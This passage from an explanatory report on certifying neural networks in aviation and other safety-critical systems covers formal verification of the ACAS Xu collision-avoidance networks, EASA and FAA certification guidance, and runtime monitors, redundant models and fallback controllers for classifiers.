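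They worked backwards from the near-collisions. They divided all possible near-collisions into 1,267,200 small sets, according to the positions, speeds and headings of the aircraft, the previous advisory, and whether the aircraft were changing height relative to each other. For each set, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier if the drone had followed a given advisory. They rounded those earlier states to a grid, ran the network on them, and kept only the ones in which it would have given that advisory. They then repeated these steps to go back another second.

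If no earlier states remain, nothing can lead to that near-collision. If the chain of earlier states reaches a distance of more than 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres), where the system is not yet active, the search has found an encounter that starts safely and ends in a near-collision. Such encounters were replayed without rounding to check that the original networks fail too. The first failures were usually found in less than a minute.

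| Drone speed | Intruder speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 154 km/h | 1,221 km/h | The drone turned as soon as the intruder came into range, but was too slow to get away |
| 125 km/h | 1,207 km/h | The drone was clear of the intruder's path, and the network turned it back into that path |
| 1,058 km/h | 1,315 km/h | The network kept turning the drone right in the last seconds, when going straight would probably have avoided the near-collision |
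| 122 km/h | 428 km/h | The advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near-collision |

The second encounter is the most troubling because the network caused the danger. Based on the published starting positions, the aircraft would have passed about 4,250 feet apart if both had flown straight, but the network's turns brought them within 254 feet of each other.

Three of the four intruders fly at around the speed of sound or faster, which few aircraft do, and the third near-collision only just counts, at 498.5 feet. The fourth involves ordinary speeds, and its likely cause is that the network receives the bearing as an angle between −180 and 180 degrees. The advisory switched exactly when the intruder, directly behind the drone, crossed from one side to the other, which makes the angle jump by 360 degrees although the aircraft have hardly moved.

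Random testing would probably have missed the fourth encounter. Bak and Tran also ran 150 million random encounters with both aircraft at the same height, in batches of 1.5 million. Each batch contained about 17 near-collisions, but no near-collision in any batch involved an intruder slower than about 1,018 km/h.

The same method can show that a restricted system is safe. With the drone's speed between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, the method found no near-collision that could start from a safe state. The proof took 32 minutes. It applies to a version of the system that rounds its inputs, and it checks the aircraft's positions only once a second, so two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second could pass through the 500-foot zone between checks. Bak and Tran say they could extend the method to cover that time.

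Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues (2023) reached a more favourable result in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*. They checked ten encounters at equal height, each with a range of starting positions, and showed that the drone stayed safe in all of them. This doesn't conflict with the result from Bak and Tran, who searched all the possibilities rather than a sample. Bak is an author of both papers.

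### How a network passes one check and fails the other

A property such as property 3 constrains each answer separately, but whether a turn helps depends on the advisories before and after it. A network that alternated every second between a strong left turn and a strong right turn would satisfy property 3, because it would never answer "clear of conflict", yet the drone would fly almost straight towards the intruder.

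The regions in such properties can also be much narrower than their descriptions suggest. In words, property 6 is that the network answers "clear of conflict" if the intruder is sufficiently far away, but the formal version covers only intruders whose heading is within 0.3 degrees of the exact opposite of the drone's. It therefore excludes the encounter in which the network caused the danger, where the intruder's heading was only 17 degrees from the drone's. Property 6 applies to the network that ordered the first turn in that encounter, when the intruder was more than 54,000 feet away, and the distance, bearing and both speeds were within its limits. Reluplex took 50 hours to prove property 6, and the proof is consistent with the failure because of the difference in heading.

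A reviewer should therefore read the formula, not just its summary. Proofs about single outputs remain useful for finding errors like the one in property 8, but a claim that the drone avoids collisions requires an analysis of whole encounters.

### Storing the exceptions

Another approach is to make the system agree with the table everywhere. In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) propose keeping the network but storing the exact table entries wherever it disagrees with the table. They call the stored entries a safety net.

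Suppose a table covers a million states and the network gives the table's best advisory in 970,000 of them. Before release, the engineers run the network on all million states and store the correct advisory for each of the 30,000 exceptions. In flight, the system rounds the measured state to the nearest grid point. It uses the stored advisory if there is one and otherwise runs the network, so it gives the table's best advisory in all million states.

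The network alone would not be good enough. An encounter may involve 50 decisions, one per second. If errors were independent, a network that is right 97% of the time would make at least one error in 78% of such encounters. In practice, errors cluster where the best advisory changes, so some encounters would have many errors and others none.

The saving depends on how compactly the engineers store the exceptions. With five scores of four bytes each, the original table takes 20 megabytes, while one of the 45 small networks takes about 0.05 megabytes. At 13 bytes per exception, the list adds 0.39 megabytes, and the network and list together are 45 times smaller than the table. At 210 bytes per exception, the list takes 6.3 megabytes, and the combined size is only three times smaller than the table.

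Damour and colleagues wanted a guarantee for the space between grid points as well. They divided the inputs into boxes with grid points at the corners and accepted the network in a box $B$ only if

$$N(B)\subseteq T(B)$$

where $N(B)$ is the set of advisories the network can give anywhere in the box and $T(B)$ is the set the table allows there. A fast, approximate tool settled the easy boxes, and Reluplex and a similar tool took two to three days over the rest. To make this feasible, the team fixed both speeds and considered only aircraft at the same height, which left 304,000 boxes. With both speeds free to vary there would be almost 37 billion, and at the same pace the check would take centuries. The team argues that the chosen speeds are usually the worst case. Bak and Tran's failures, with their large differences in speed, are a reason to doubt that.

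### The German Aerospace Center's study

In August 2026, researchers at the German Aerospace Center published the first version of this design that others can download and reproduce. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) applies it to two simplified open-source systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents. The researchers ran the networks on every grid point and stored each disagreement.

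| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average agreement with the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Both systems would fit on a current flight computer with 512 megabytes of memory, and each chooses an advisory in well under a thousandth of a second on a desktop computer.

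Christensen and colleagues report memory reductions of almost three orders of magnitude (about 860-fold) for the horizontal system and slightly more than one (about 18-fold) for the vertical. Both figures are relative to the 4 GiB that a full ACAS X table needs, but the tables for these simplified systems are far smaller. If each score takes four bytes, they would occupy about 41 MiB and 1,250 MiB, so the reductions would be roughly ninefold and sixfold.

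Even that comparison favours the networks, because they learned only which advisory is best, not the scores. A plain list of the best advisory for each grid point, at one byte each, would take about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical. In both cases the list would give the same answers and be smaller than the network and its exceptions, so the network saves no space for tables of this size. Christensen and colleagues estimate that better packing would bring the vertical system down to about 20 MiB, but the plain list could also shrink, to about 17 MiB, because half a byte is enough to distinguish nine advisories.

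The design might save more memory at full scale, where a plain list would be far too large. The study estimates that the complete specification for uncrewed aircraft would have about 1.2 billion states per network instead of 53,792. But if there were still 40 networks with exceptions in 0.35% of states, the exceptions alone would take up more than 2 gigabytes at 13 bytes each. The design would fit on the same flight computer only if the networks became more accurate or the exceptions much more compact.

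The guarantee of complete agreement applies only at the grid points. Between them, the system uses the answer for the nearest point, while the original tables interpolate. The horizontal grid has 41 bearings. If they are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, and rounding can shift the bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. For an intruder 50,000 feet away, that is a sideways error of almost 4,000 feet. Damour and colleagues' boxes avoid this gap but cover only one pair of speeds. The horizontal system in the German study also fixes both speeds, at 200 feet per second, so none of the four failing encounters could occur in it.

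### What agreement with the table leaves unproved

A system that always agrees with the table also repeats the table's mistakes. In the 2016 simulations, the network had 1.27 near-collisions per 10,000 encounters and the table had 1.55, so correcting every disagreement would have raised the network's rate to the table's. Bak and Tran tested only the networks, so it is unknown whether the table would also have turned the drone back into the intruder's path. If it would have, storing exceptions can't prevent that near-collision. Running the original table on the four encounters would show whether it makes the same turn, and would take little work compared with the proofs.

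Only evidence from outside the table can show that its model or costs are wrong. For ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, the developers flew 279 scripted encounters and later flew the system across the United States for nine months. According to Katz and colleagues, the scripted flights revealed several performance problems, and the longer trial led to changes in the alerts and in the software that tracks other aircraft. A perfect copy of the earlier table would have had the same problems.

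When the sensors are uncertain, ACAS X averages each advisory's scores over several possible states, so a system that matches only the best advisory for each state can choose differently. Suppose the intruder is in state 1 with a probability of 60% and in state 2 with 40%. In state 1, a left turn scores 10 and flying on scores 9; in state 2, they score 0 and 8. Flying on averages 8.6 and turning left averages 6, so ACAS X advises flying on. A system that stores only the best advisory has "left" for state 1 and "fly on" for state 2. If it goes by the more likely state, it turns left, even though it agrees with the table at both grid points. Julian, Lopez and colleagues trained their network on the scores for this reason.

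The comparison also leaves out measurement errors. Bearings estimated from transponder signals are imprecise, and their errors tend to persist from one second to the next, so averaging over time removes only part of them. ACAS X checks position broadcasts against transponder replies before relying on them, but if a false signal gets through, even a perfect table will produce advice for an aircraft that isn't there.

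## What will aviation authorities ask for before a learned component may fly?

Before installing a collision-avoidance network in an aircraft, a manufacturer would have to convince the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe that the network is safe enough. How much evidence the agency asks for depends on what could happen if the network failed.

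### Grading software by its worst failure

Engineers assess what the failure of each function could do to the aircraft and the people in it, then give the software a design assurance level from A to E. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, links the levels to five classes of severity. The level depends on the use, so the same network can fall under several. Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023), in *Runway Sign Classifier*, describe three versions of a system that finds and reads airport signs in pictures from a camera on the aircraft:

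| Level | Effect of failure | Version of the sign reader |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | Catastrophic (A) or hazardous (B) | Helps to steer an aircraft that taxis by itself; the level depends on the type of aircraft |
| C | Major | Warns the crew, or brakes, when the aircraft is about to pass a holding-position sign without permission |
| D | Minor | Shows the signs to pilots, who still watch the taxiway themselves |
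| E | No safety effect | None |

Society also accepts more risk from some aircraft than from others. The FAA suggests that level D may be enough for a small drone even if a failure could lead to loss of control.

### The assumption that a trained network breaks

Both authorities accept DO-178C as the standard for airborne software. Like ISO 26262 for cars, it assumes that engineers refine written requirements until a reviewer can trace every piece of code to one of them. From level C upwards, testers must show that their tests have run every statement in the program. If a program contains the rule "warn when the intruder is within 500 feet" and no test uses a shorter distance, the coverage report shows that the warning statement never ran. An engineer then adds a test or finds that the statement does not belong in the program.

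Engineers can't trace requirements all the way to code in a neural network. The FAA explains that designers can't derive the lowest-level requirements from the higher-level ones, because the trained network takes the place of the lowest level. Even for the collision-avoidance network, where a table specifies the correct scores, no engineer can say which of the 13,305 parameters implement a particular entry.

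Code coverage also stops being informative for a neural network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025), who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that one test can achieve 100% coverage because every input passes through the whole network. That test runs practically all the code but tries only one of the network's many patterns of active and inactive nodes.

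### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw the development of an aircraft system as a V. The left arm runs from the aircraft's requirements down to the code, and the right arm runs back up through tests of larger and larger parts. EASA adds a second V for data and training, which turns the drawing into a W.

The applicant first defines the operational domain, which covers what the component is for and the conditions in which it must work. A narrow domain can make the learning problem much easier. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes a runway detector whose training data include every runway it will encounter in service. The network never has to recognise an unknown runway, but it still has to cope with new weather, different light and repainted markings.

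The applicant next sets requirements for the data, which must be complete, correctly labelled and similar to what the component will meet in its operational domain. The applicant then checks the images against these requirements and keeps the training, validation and test sets separate. For the sign reader, Dmitriev and colleagues specified three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, and three ranges each of distance, camera height and sideways offset. They tagged each image with the requirements it met, so that software could count how many images supported each requirement.

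The published counts show why this is useful. The conditions allow 1,296 combinations, but the data set has only 552 images, 48 of them in snow, so most combinations have no image. The counts for the four times of day add up to 552, but those for the four kinds of weather add up to 480, so 72 images apparently have no weather tag.

Developers train the model on the ground with labelled examples. They must record the data, settings and training runs behind each version so that engineers can trace a fault to its origin. EASA wants the training software qualified only if the developer relies on it as evidence, and prefers to focus on the finished model. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says that certified systems may not learn during operation, so any improvement has to come as a controlled update.

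The developer then checks the trained model against its performance targets on independent data. Next, the developer produces the version that will run on the aircraft, usually by converting the trained model. This may mean translating it into another programming language or storing its parameters with fewer digits so that it fits on a certified computer. In the collision-avoidance network, rounding alone could change the advice.

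EASA requires evidence that converting the trained model to run on the aircraft's computer has not degraded it. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, testers have to check this on the assembled system, because they can't establish it by examining the software and hardware separately. If the manufacturer later changes the computer, it must work out which evidence to produce again.

### Generalisation, robustness, explanation and security

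For generalisation, EASA asks for a numerical limit on how far performance could fall on new inputs. The safety assessment for the runway detector set level C and a failure probability of at most 1 in 10,000 per approach. By the $3/p$ rule, showing with 95% confidence that the detector meets this limit takes about 30,000 independent approaches without a failure. A hundred aircraft each making ten approaches a day could fly that many in a month, but approaches to the same runway in the same weather would hardly be independent. EASA acknowledges that research is still needed to find efficient and practicable ways to meet some of its objectives.

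Under robustness, EASA includes behaviour in unusual or adverse conditions, such as heavy fog, as well as resistance to small changes in the input.

EASA expects different explanations for different audiences. Engineers and investigators need to understand how the model came to behave as it does, perhaps with a heat map of the parts of an image that influenced its answer. Pilots need information in time to use it, such as a warning that the camera's view is too poor. If nobody can fully explain the model, EASA expects additional safety measures. It also wants recordings from service for monitoring and accident investigations. According to Halldale's article, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, goes further and considers "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical use.

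For security, EASA's guidance contains a separate set of objectives that grow stricter with risk. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants how they protect their data sets and how they will detect cyber threats and misuse after release. The first issue of the planned industry standard, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, will not cover information security or human factors, according to a presentation by the committee writing it (SAE International & EUROCAE, 2025). A manufacturer would therefore have to deal separately with a tampered data set or an altered airport sign.

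### Where the rules stand in December 2026

EASA's latest finished guidance is Issue 02 of its concept paper, from March 2024. EASA describes the paper as usable but not definitive, and can apply the paper's objectives to individual projects until formal rules exist. The paper sorts systems by how much human involvement they keep: Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention. This scale is separate from the A-to-E severity scale because even a system that only advises a pilot can give dangerous advice.

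Proposed Issue 03, published on 3 June 2026, extends the guidance to Level 3, to reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) and to symbolic AI (which works from explicit rules and knowledge). EASA took comments on it until 12 August.

The formal rules are at an earlier stage. On 10 November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment that responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It sets out a general framework, which a second proposal is meant to connect to the existing rules for each part of aviation. AINonline's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that the consultation would last three months and that the second proposal was planned for 2026. EASA's list of recent work for its September 2026 conference includes only the first proposal.

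The FAA is working from individual projects towards general rules. It expects its existing regulations to be adequate for models that don't change in service, because the regulations require equipment to perform its intended function safely without prescribing a technology. But it considers the existing software guidance inadequate, and settles the missing details with each applicant in a document called an issue paper. Its 2024 roadmap planned broader position papers for early 2026. By late September, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts on any subject.

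SAE International and EUROCAE, the European organisation for aviation equipment standards, are writing the joint standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting material, including worked use cases, is due in June 2027.

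Both authorities take part in the committee but have reservations. EASA worries that the standard will arrive too late to support its rulemaking. The FAA thinks the draft concentrates too much on how developers build a model and too little on the model they install. It wants requirements and evidence for six characteristics of the installed model: its agreement with the expected outputs, its behaviour inside and outside the intended conditions, its expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, its sensitivity to small changes in input, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs.

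### What has fitted the existing rules

Collins Aerospace and the FAA have agreed on a way to certify a small network that recommends cruising altitudes. The function is level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins had to describe the network and its operating conditions, the training data and process, and the test results. Like the collision-avoidance network, this one replaces a more demanding calculation, so its developers can compute the right answer for any test input. The agreement therefore offers little guidance for a network that recognises things in pictures.

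The runway-sign study comes closer to that problem and reaches level C, though as a university exercise and not as an approval. Dmitriev and colleagues run two networks side by side. Different people built them, using different designs and programming languages, and the training images came from two flight simulators. A monitor passes on an answer only if both networks name the same sign and their boxes overlap enough. Otherwise it marks the output as invalid. This lets each network meet level D requirements while the whole system aims for level C.

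Dmitriev and colleagues examined 23 objectives that level C adds and that machine learning might affect. They met 14 directly. For four others, which concern the code on the aircraft, they tested the trained model instead. The remaining five, including requirements tracing and test coverage, have no satisfactory equivalent for a network, so they rely on the two-network design to justify them.

The monitor is better at stopping wrong answers than at preventing missing ones. Suppose each network independently misreads 2% of signs. Both are wrong for only 0.04% of signs, and even then the monitor blocks the answer unless they make the same mistake. But exactly one is wrong for almost 4% of signs, and the crew gets no answer for those. If the system is supposed to brake before a runway, a missing answer can be the dangerous failure. The team set the overlap that the monitor requires at 0.32 to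 keep the system available more than 95% of the time. That availability target is reasonable engineering, but the team didn't derive it from an acceptable rate of missed signs.

The networks may also fail together, since both learned from simulated pictures and fog hides a sign from both. It's unclear whether EASA would accept the two-network arrangement. The sign reader's level C depends on treating each network as level D, but Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA allows no reduction in level merely because a network is part of a larger system.

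### Why levels A and B remain closed

EASA will not initially accept learned components at level A or B, and the first issue of the joint standard applies only up to level C. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute these limits to a lack of operational experience and accepted assurance methods. DO-178C is also strictest at level A, where tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. This requirement is even less meaningful for a neural network than statement coverage is.

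Testing can't show that a learned component meets the failure-rate limit for critical functions, because that would take billions of failure-free hours. Mathematical proof could replace some of this testing, and EASA is following work on it, but the proofs for collision avoidance covered small networks and restricted conditions.

In 2024 the FAA thought that it and other authorities might agree on methods for highly critical systems within three to five years if research was focused. A system that reads signs to steer an aircraft along a taxiway would have to wait for those methods.

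### Present standards or new ones?

The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents American manufacturers, argues in *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation* for reusing existing standards and adding new rules only where there are gaps. It wants authorities to judge the safety of the whole system rather than regulate the model inside it, and to hold a system with a neural network to the same safety requirements as a conventional one that poses the same risk. An interviewee in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* says pilots care whether a feature works and warns them when it fails, whatever technology it uses.

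Regulators and standards bodies say the gaps are real. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, the committee's analysis of existing standards, starts from the position that those standards can't be used reliably for AI. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on a three-year US research project, recommends new standards and certification processes. EASA says it is keeping the same safety expectations and asking for the additional evidence needed to show that a learned system meets them.

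The manufacturers are right that the regulations already require equipment to work and its failures to be tolerable. Their case for DO-178C is weaker. A company could meet its statement coverage objective by running a single test, which would show almost nothing about the network. Asking for evidence of generalisation instead doesn't hold the network to a higher safety standard, because ordinary software gets much of its assurance from tracing and coverage, and a network can't.

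The FAA is right that good training records don't show that the installed model works, but the test results it wants are hard to interpret without the records EASA wants, because a reviewer has to know whether the test data resemble actual flights. Because the authorities disagree, a manufacturer that sells in both the US and Europe may need to prepare two sets of evidence for the same network. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that this could make some projects too expensive to pursue.

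## What protects people when the classifier is wrong?

Nobody can show that a classifier is never wrong, so engineers also set requirements for the parts around it. A runtime monitor can check each output, other models or sensors can examine the same scene, and a simpler controller can take over. The runway-sign reader gives no answer when its two networks disagree, so many of their mistakes never reach the crew. Ruggieri and Pugnana write in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* that a system can respond to an uncertain output by withholding it, passing the input to another model or a human expert, or telling the user how uncertain it is.

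### What a monitor saves and what it costs

Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs. A monitor catches 90% of its errors but also rejects 5% of its correct outputs. Let $\varepsilon$ be the classifier's error rate, $r$ the share of errors the monitor catches and $f$ the share of correct outputs it rejects. Then

$$\text{errors passed on}=(1-r)\,\varepsilon=0.1\%\qquad\qquad \text{correct outputs lost}=f\,(1-\varepsilon)=4.95\%$$

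For 10,000 outputs, this gives:

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Passed on | 9,405 | 10 |
| Rejected | 495 | 90 |

The monitor removes nine errors in ten, but 85% of the outputs it rejects are correct. This proportion rises as the classifier improves, because there are fewer errors to catch but the monitor still rejects just as many correct outputs. At a classifier error rate of 0.1%, about 98% of the rejected outputs would be correct.

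In face payment, a rejection means the payment is declined and the customer uses a card instead. If 100 of 10,000 payments would charge the wrong person, and each wrong charge costs the bank £20, the monitor saves £1,800 but declines 495 valid payments. It pays for itself if each needless decline costs less than about £3.60. If only one payment in 10,000 would charge the wrong person, the monitor saves £18 on average and declines about 500 valid payments, so it pays for itself only if each needless decline costs less than 4 pence.

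At the same error rates, with a road camera taking ten images a second, the monitor misses 36 errors an hour and rejects 1,782 correct outputs, about one every two seconds. A car that braked each time would be undrivable. Engineers could instead make the car slow down only after five rejections in a row. If rejections were independent, that would happen about once every 40 hours. But rejections, like misses, tend to come in runs. If each rejection had a 70% chance of being followed by another, the car would slow down about 150 times an hour. Waiting for five images also takes half a second, in which a car at 60 km/h travels 8 metres.

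An aircraft can't stop. In an encounter with 50 advisories, the same monitor would reject at least one about 95% of the time if rejections were independent. The system could repeat the previous advisory for a second, but someone would have to specify how long an old advisory remains safe to follow. The prototypes that store exceptions for the collision-avoidance network avoid this problem because they can replace a wrong advisory with a trusted one.

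*Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar distinction between industries. Railway equipment already treats a component as faulty if it gives no output for several cycles, and goes into a safe state. A car can miss an occasional traffic-sign reading as long as it recognises the sign early enough. In aerospace, a rejected output must not shut the equipment down.

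### Rejecting doubtful answers

Most classifiers give each class a score, and the simplest monitor rejects an answer whose score is below a threshold. Khokhar and colleagues tried a threshold of 0.8 on several classifiers that look for attacks in network traffic. For a logistic regression, wrong answers fell from 24.5% to 1.7%, but the monitor rejected 62.1% of all answers. A decision tree was wrong on 12.3% of the same data, but it scored every answer 100%, so the threshold had no effect. A requirement should therefore state what share of errors the monitor must catch and what share of correct answers it may reject, and let engineers set the threshold for each classifier.

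A monitor can also combine several measures of uncertainty. *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers* (Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli, 2023) describes a monitor called SPROUT that uses nine kinds, including how evenly the scores are spread over the classes and whether other classifiers give the same answer. A separate classifier, trained on more than 13 million outputs marked right or wrong, uses these measures to decide whether to reject the original classifier's answer. SPROUT withholds a rejected answer rather than correcting it, and the rest of the system can detect and handle the missing answer.

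Zoppi and colleagues got their best result when they applied SPROUT to a logistic regression that was wrong on 22.63% of its inputs. SPROUT rejected 22.64% of the answers, and no errors remained. In a weaker case, it halved a decision tree's errors, but 40% of the answers it rejected were correct, so the share of inputs that received a correct answer fell from 85.2% to 80.2%.

In *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers*, Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2026) extended the tests to 35 data sets and more than 20 classifiers. They trained SPROUT on some of the data sets and tested it on others, which reasonably approximates using it on a new task. Results for images varied widely. One network's errors on photographs of food fell from 16.7% to 3.3%, while errors on flowers and facial expressions fell only slightly. SPROUT also made classification four to five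 times slower. A network that takes 30 milliseconds per image would need up to 150, too long for a camera that captures an image every 100 milliseconds.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Other monitors, like SMIRK's second network, reject inputs unlike the training data, whatever score the classifier gives them. They work best when the classifier gets the unfamiliar inputs wrong. In the 2025 study of fail-controlled classifiers, the researchers removed some types of attack or fault from the training data but kept them in the test. On data about faults in a metro system, where 12% of test inputs were unfamiliar, checking the inputs cut a classifier's errors from 12.6% to almost zero and rejected hardly any correct answers. On network traffic, where 20% were unfamiliar, a similar check combined with a score threshold cut errors from 12.3% to 2.5% but rejected 22.3% of all answers. More than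 half of the rejected answers were correct, probably because the classifier classified many of the unfamiliar attacks correctly.

Early results for images were poor. In *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021) concluded that the monitors they tested were no more accurate than a random one. One monitor tried to reconstruct the image, one compared the network's internal values with those seen in training, and one examined the network's output scores. The researchers built 79 test sets from photographs of traffic signs and everyday objects, adding unfamiliar classes, noise, weather effects, severe camera faults and adversarial changes.

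Scores varied widely around the average. On German traffic signs, the reconstruction monitor scored 0.81 in heavy snow and −0.28 in heavy fog. The monitors also lowered scores on ordinary images. The sign classifier scored 0.96 without a monitor but between 0.50 and 0.64 with one, because the monitors rejected so many correct answers. The network in these tests was small and old-fashioned, so the exact scores are weak evidence about current systems.

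In a more recent aviation experiment, reported in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) trained a network to find runways in synthetic images and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. It was wrong on 20.2% of the images, partly because the test required its boxes around the runways to fit closely. They then tried three monitors. The first uses position and attitude data to check that the aircraft is within the intended landing approach. The second rejects images whose brightness, saturation, amount of detail or number of edges is extreme compared with the training images. The third compares the network's internal values with those recorded during correct detections.

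The final column below gives the errors that would remain if a monitor rejected the same number of images at random.

| Monitor | Wrong and passed on | Correct and rejected | Wrong and passed on, random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Landing approach | 15.6% | 15.9% | 16.1% |
| Image statistics | 16.1% | 15.0% | 16.3% |
| Internal values | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 12.0% |

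Together the monitors caught almost half of the errors but rejected about 41% of all images. Rejecting the same share at random would have caught nearly as many errors. The network was still wrong on 17.7% of the images that passed, hardly better than the original 20.2%. Only the monitor of internal values was clearly better than chance. The comparison slightly undervalues the landing-approach monitor, which is meant to reject images from outside the intended conditions even when the network is right. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors reject too many correct outputs to be used in safety-critical systems yet.

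The researchers also corrupted the test images in five ways. With the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images, and the image-statistics monitor rejected every one. With a medium-strength blur imitating frosted glass, the network was wrong on 38.6%, and the monitor let through most of those errors, leaving 32.7%. The requirement "shall detect corrupted images" is therefore too vague. It needs to specify each kind of corruption and its strength, the share of resulting errors to catch, the false alarms allowed on clean images, and the time available for detection.

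### Several models, the same mistakes

Combining models helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, trained several networks to read handwritten digits and accepted an answer only if two of them agreed. One network was wrong on 0.42% of the test images and another on 0.49%. They gave the same wrong answer on 0.21%, about a hundred times the 0.002% on which both would have been wrong if their errors had been independent. They disagreed on a further 0.46%, and the system gave no answer for those images.

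Those two networks had the same design and differed only in numerical precision. But a network with a different design was wrong on 1.6% of images and shared errors with the first on 0.19%. Each pairing therefore exposed only about half of the better network's errors. The networks had learned from the same 60,000 images, and some digits are probably hard for any network to read.

Recent evidence on a larger scale comes from language models. It doesn't give an error rate for a pair of pedestrian detectors, but it shows the same pattern:

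- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that pairs often chose the same wrong answer. Models from the same company tended to agree more on their errors, and so did more accurate models.
- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.
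- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model knew the answer to 98.4%, but models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.
- *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested pairs of small classifiers that judge claims from a language model's internal values. Disagreement exposed only about 40% of the better one's errors.

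The finding about accurate models is the most worrying for safety, because two networks may share more of their remaining errors as they improve. Engineers therefore can't assume that more accurate networks will also be more independent.

Sensors that work differently are less likely to fail together. For example, darkness affects a camera but not a laser scanner. Engineers still have to specify what the car does when the sensors disagree. Suppose each of two sensors misses 2% of pedestrians and raises a false alarm in 1% of empty scenes, all independently. If the car brakes when either sensor reports a pedestrian, it misses 0.04% of pedestrians but brakes in about 2% of empty scenes. If it brakes only when both report one, false alarms fall to 0.01% but misses rise to almost 4%. If each sensor also misses half of the pedestrians the other misses, a car that brakes when either reports one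 misses 1% of pedestrians, 25 times as many as when the errors are independent.

### A simple controller that takes over

In what engineers call a simplex architecture, a complex controller normally runs the system while a simple one, which engineers can check thoroughly, stands by. A switching rule hands over control while the simple controller can still reach a safe state. For a car that must stop before an obstacle, the rule is to hand over no later than at distance

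$$d = v\,t+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $v$ is the speed, $t$ the time needed to detect the problem and apply the brakes, and $a$ the braking rate. At 20 metres per second, with $t$ at half a second and braking at 7 m/s², the distance is 39 metres. If detection takes a second longer, it grows to 59 metres. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it is 60 metres even with the shorter delay. The requirement must therefore cover the sensor's range, the delay and the worst road surface together.

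Volvo's built-in emergency brake, which Uber had switched off, could have been such a fallback in the Tempe crash. A driver can also be the fallback, but only while watching the road.

AVSI (2020), an aerospace research cooperative, included among its certification questions whether this architecture works for all machine-learning applications and when it can't. It can't work, for example, when only the learned component can detect that something is wrong. Ferreira and colleagues point out that distance and speed sensors can check whether a vehicle will stop in time, but usually no other sensor can confirm what an image shows. A laser scanner can find an obstacle but can't read the number on a speed-limit sign.

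In the other case, no simple action is safe. A drone with another aircraft closing in may be in danger whether it flies straight on or turns, so a simple controller would have to solve much of the original problem. By contrast, a landing aircraft that loses its runway detector can climb away and try again if it has enough height and fuel.

### Does a learned monitor only move the problem?

Many of these monitors are themselves learned from data, which the European space handbook advises against. SPROUT's version for images shows why, because its decisions depend most on whether five other networks agree with the classifier, so it is likely to miss an error that all six share.

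A learned monitor doesn't reduce the amount of testing either. Suppose engineers want at most one undetected error in 10,000 outputs, and plan to combine a classifier that is wrong on 1% of inputs with a monitor that misses at most 1% of the errors. By the $3/p$ rule, they need about 300 classifier errors, all caught, to support the monitor's 1% figure. The classifier takes about 30,000 outputs to make 300 errors, and testing the two together would also take about 30,000. They could produce errors faster by corrupting images, but the result would then apply only to errors of that kind.

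The monitor can still make the system safer, because a missing answer is often easier to handle than a wrong one. The monitor only has to catch a useful share of the errors, while the classifier has to get the answer right. Dario and colleagues also note that engineers can verify monitors that follow fixed rules. But in their experiment, the rule-based check of the landing approach caught less than a quarter of the errors. The rest occurred under conditions that the rules allowed.

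### Attacks on the monitor

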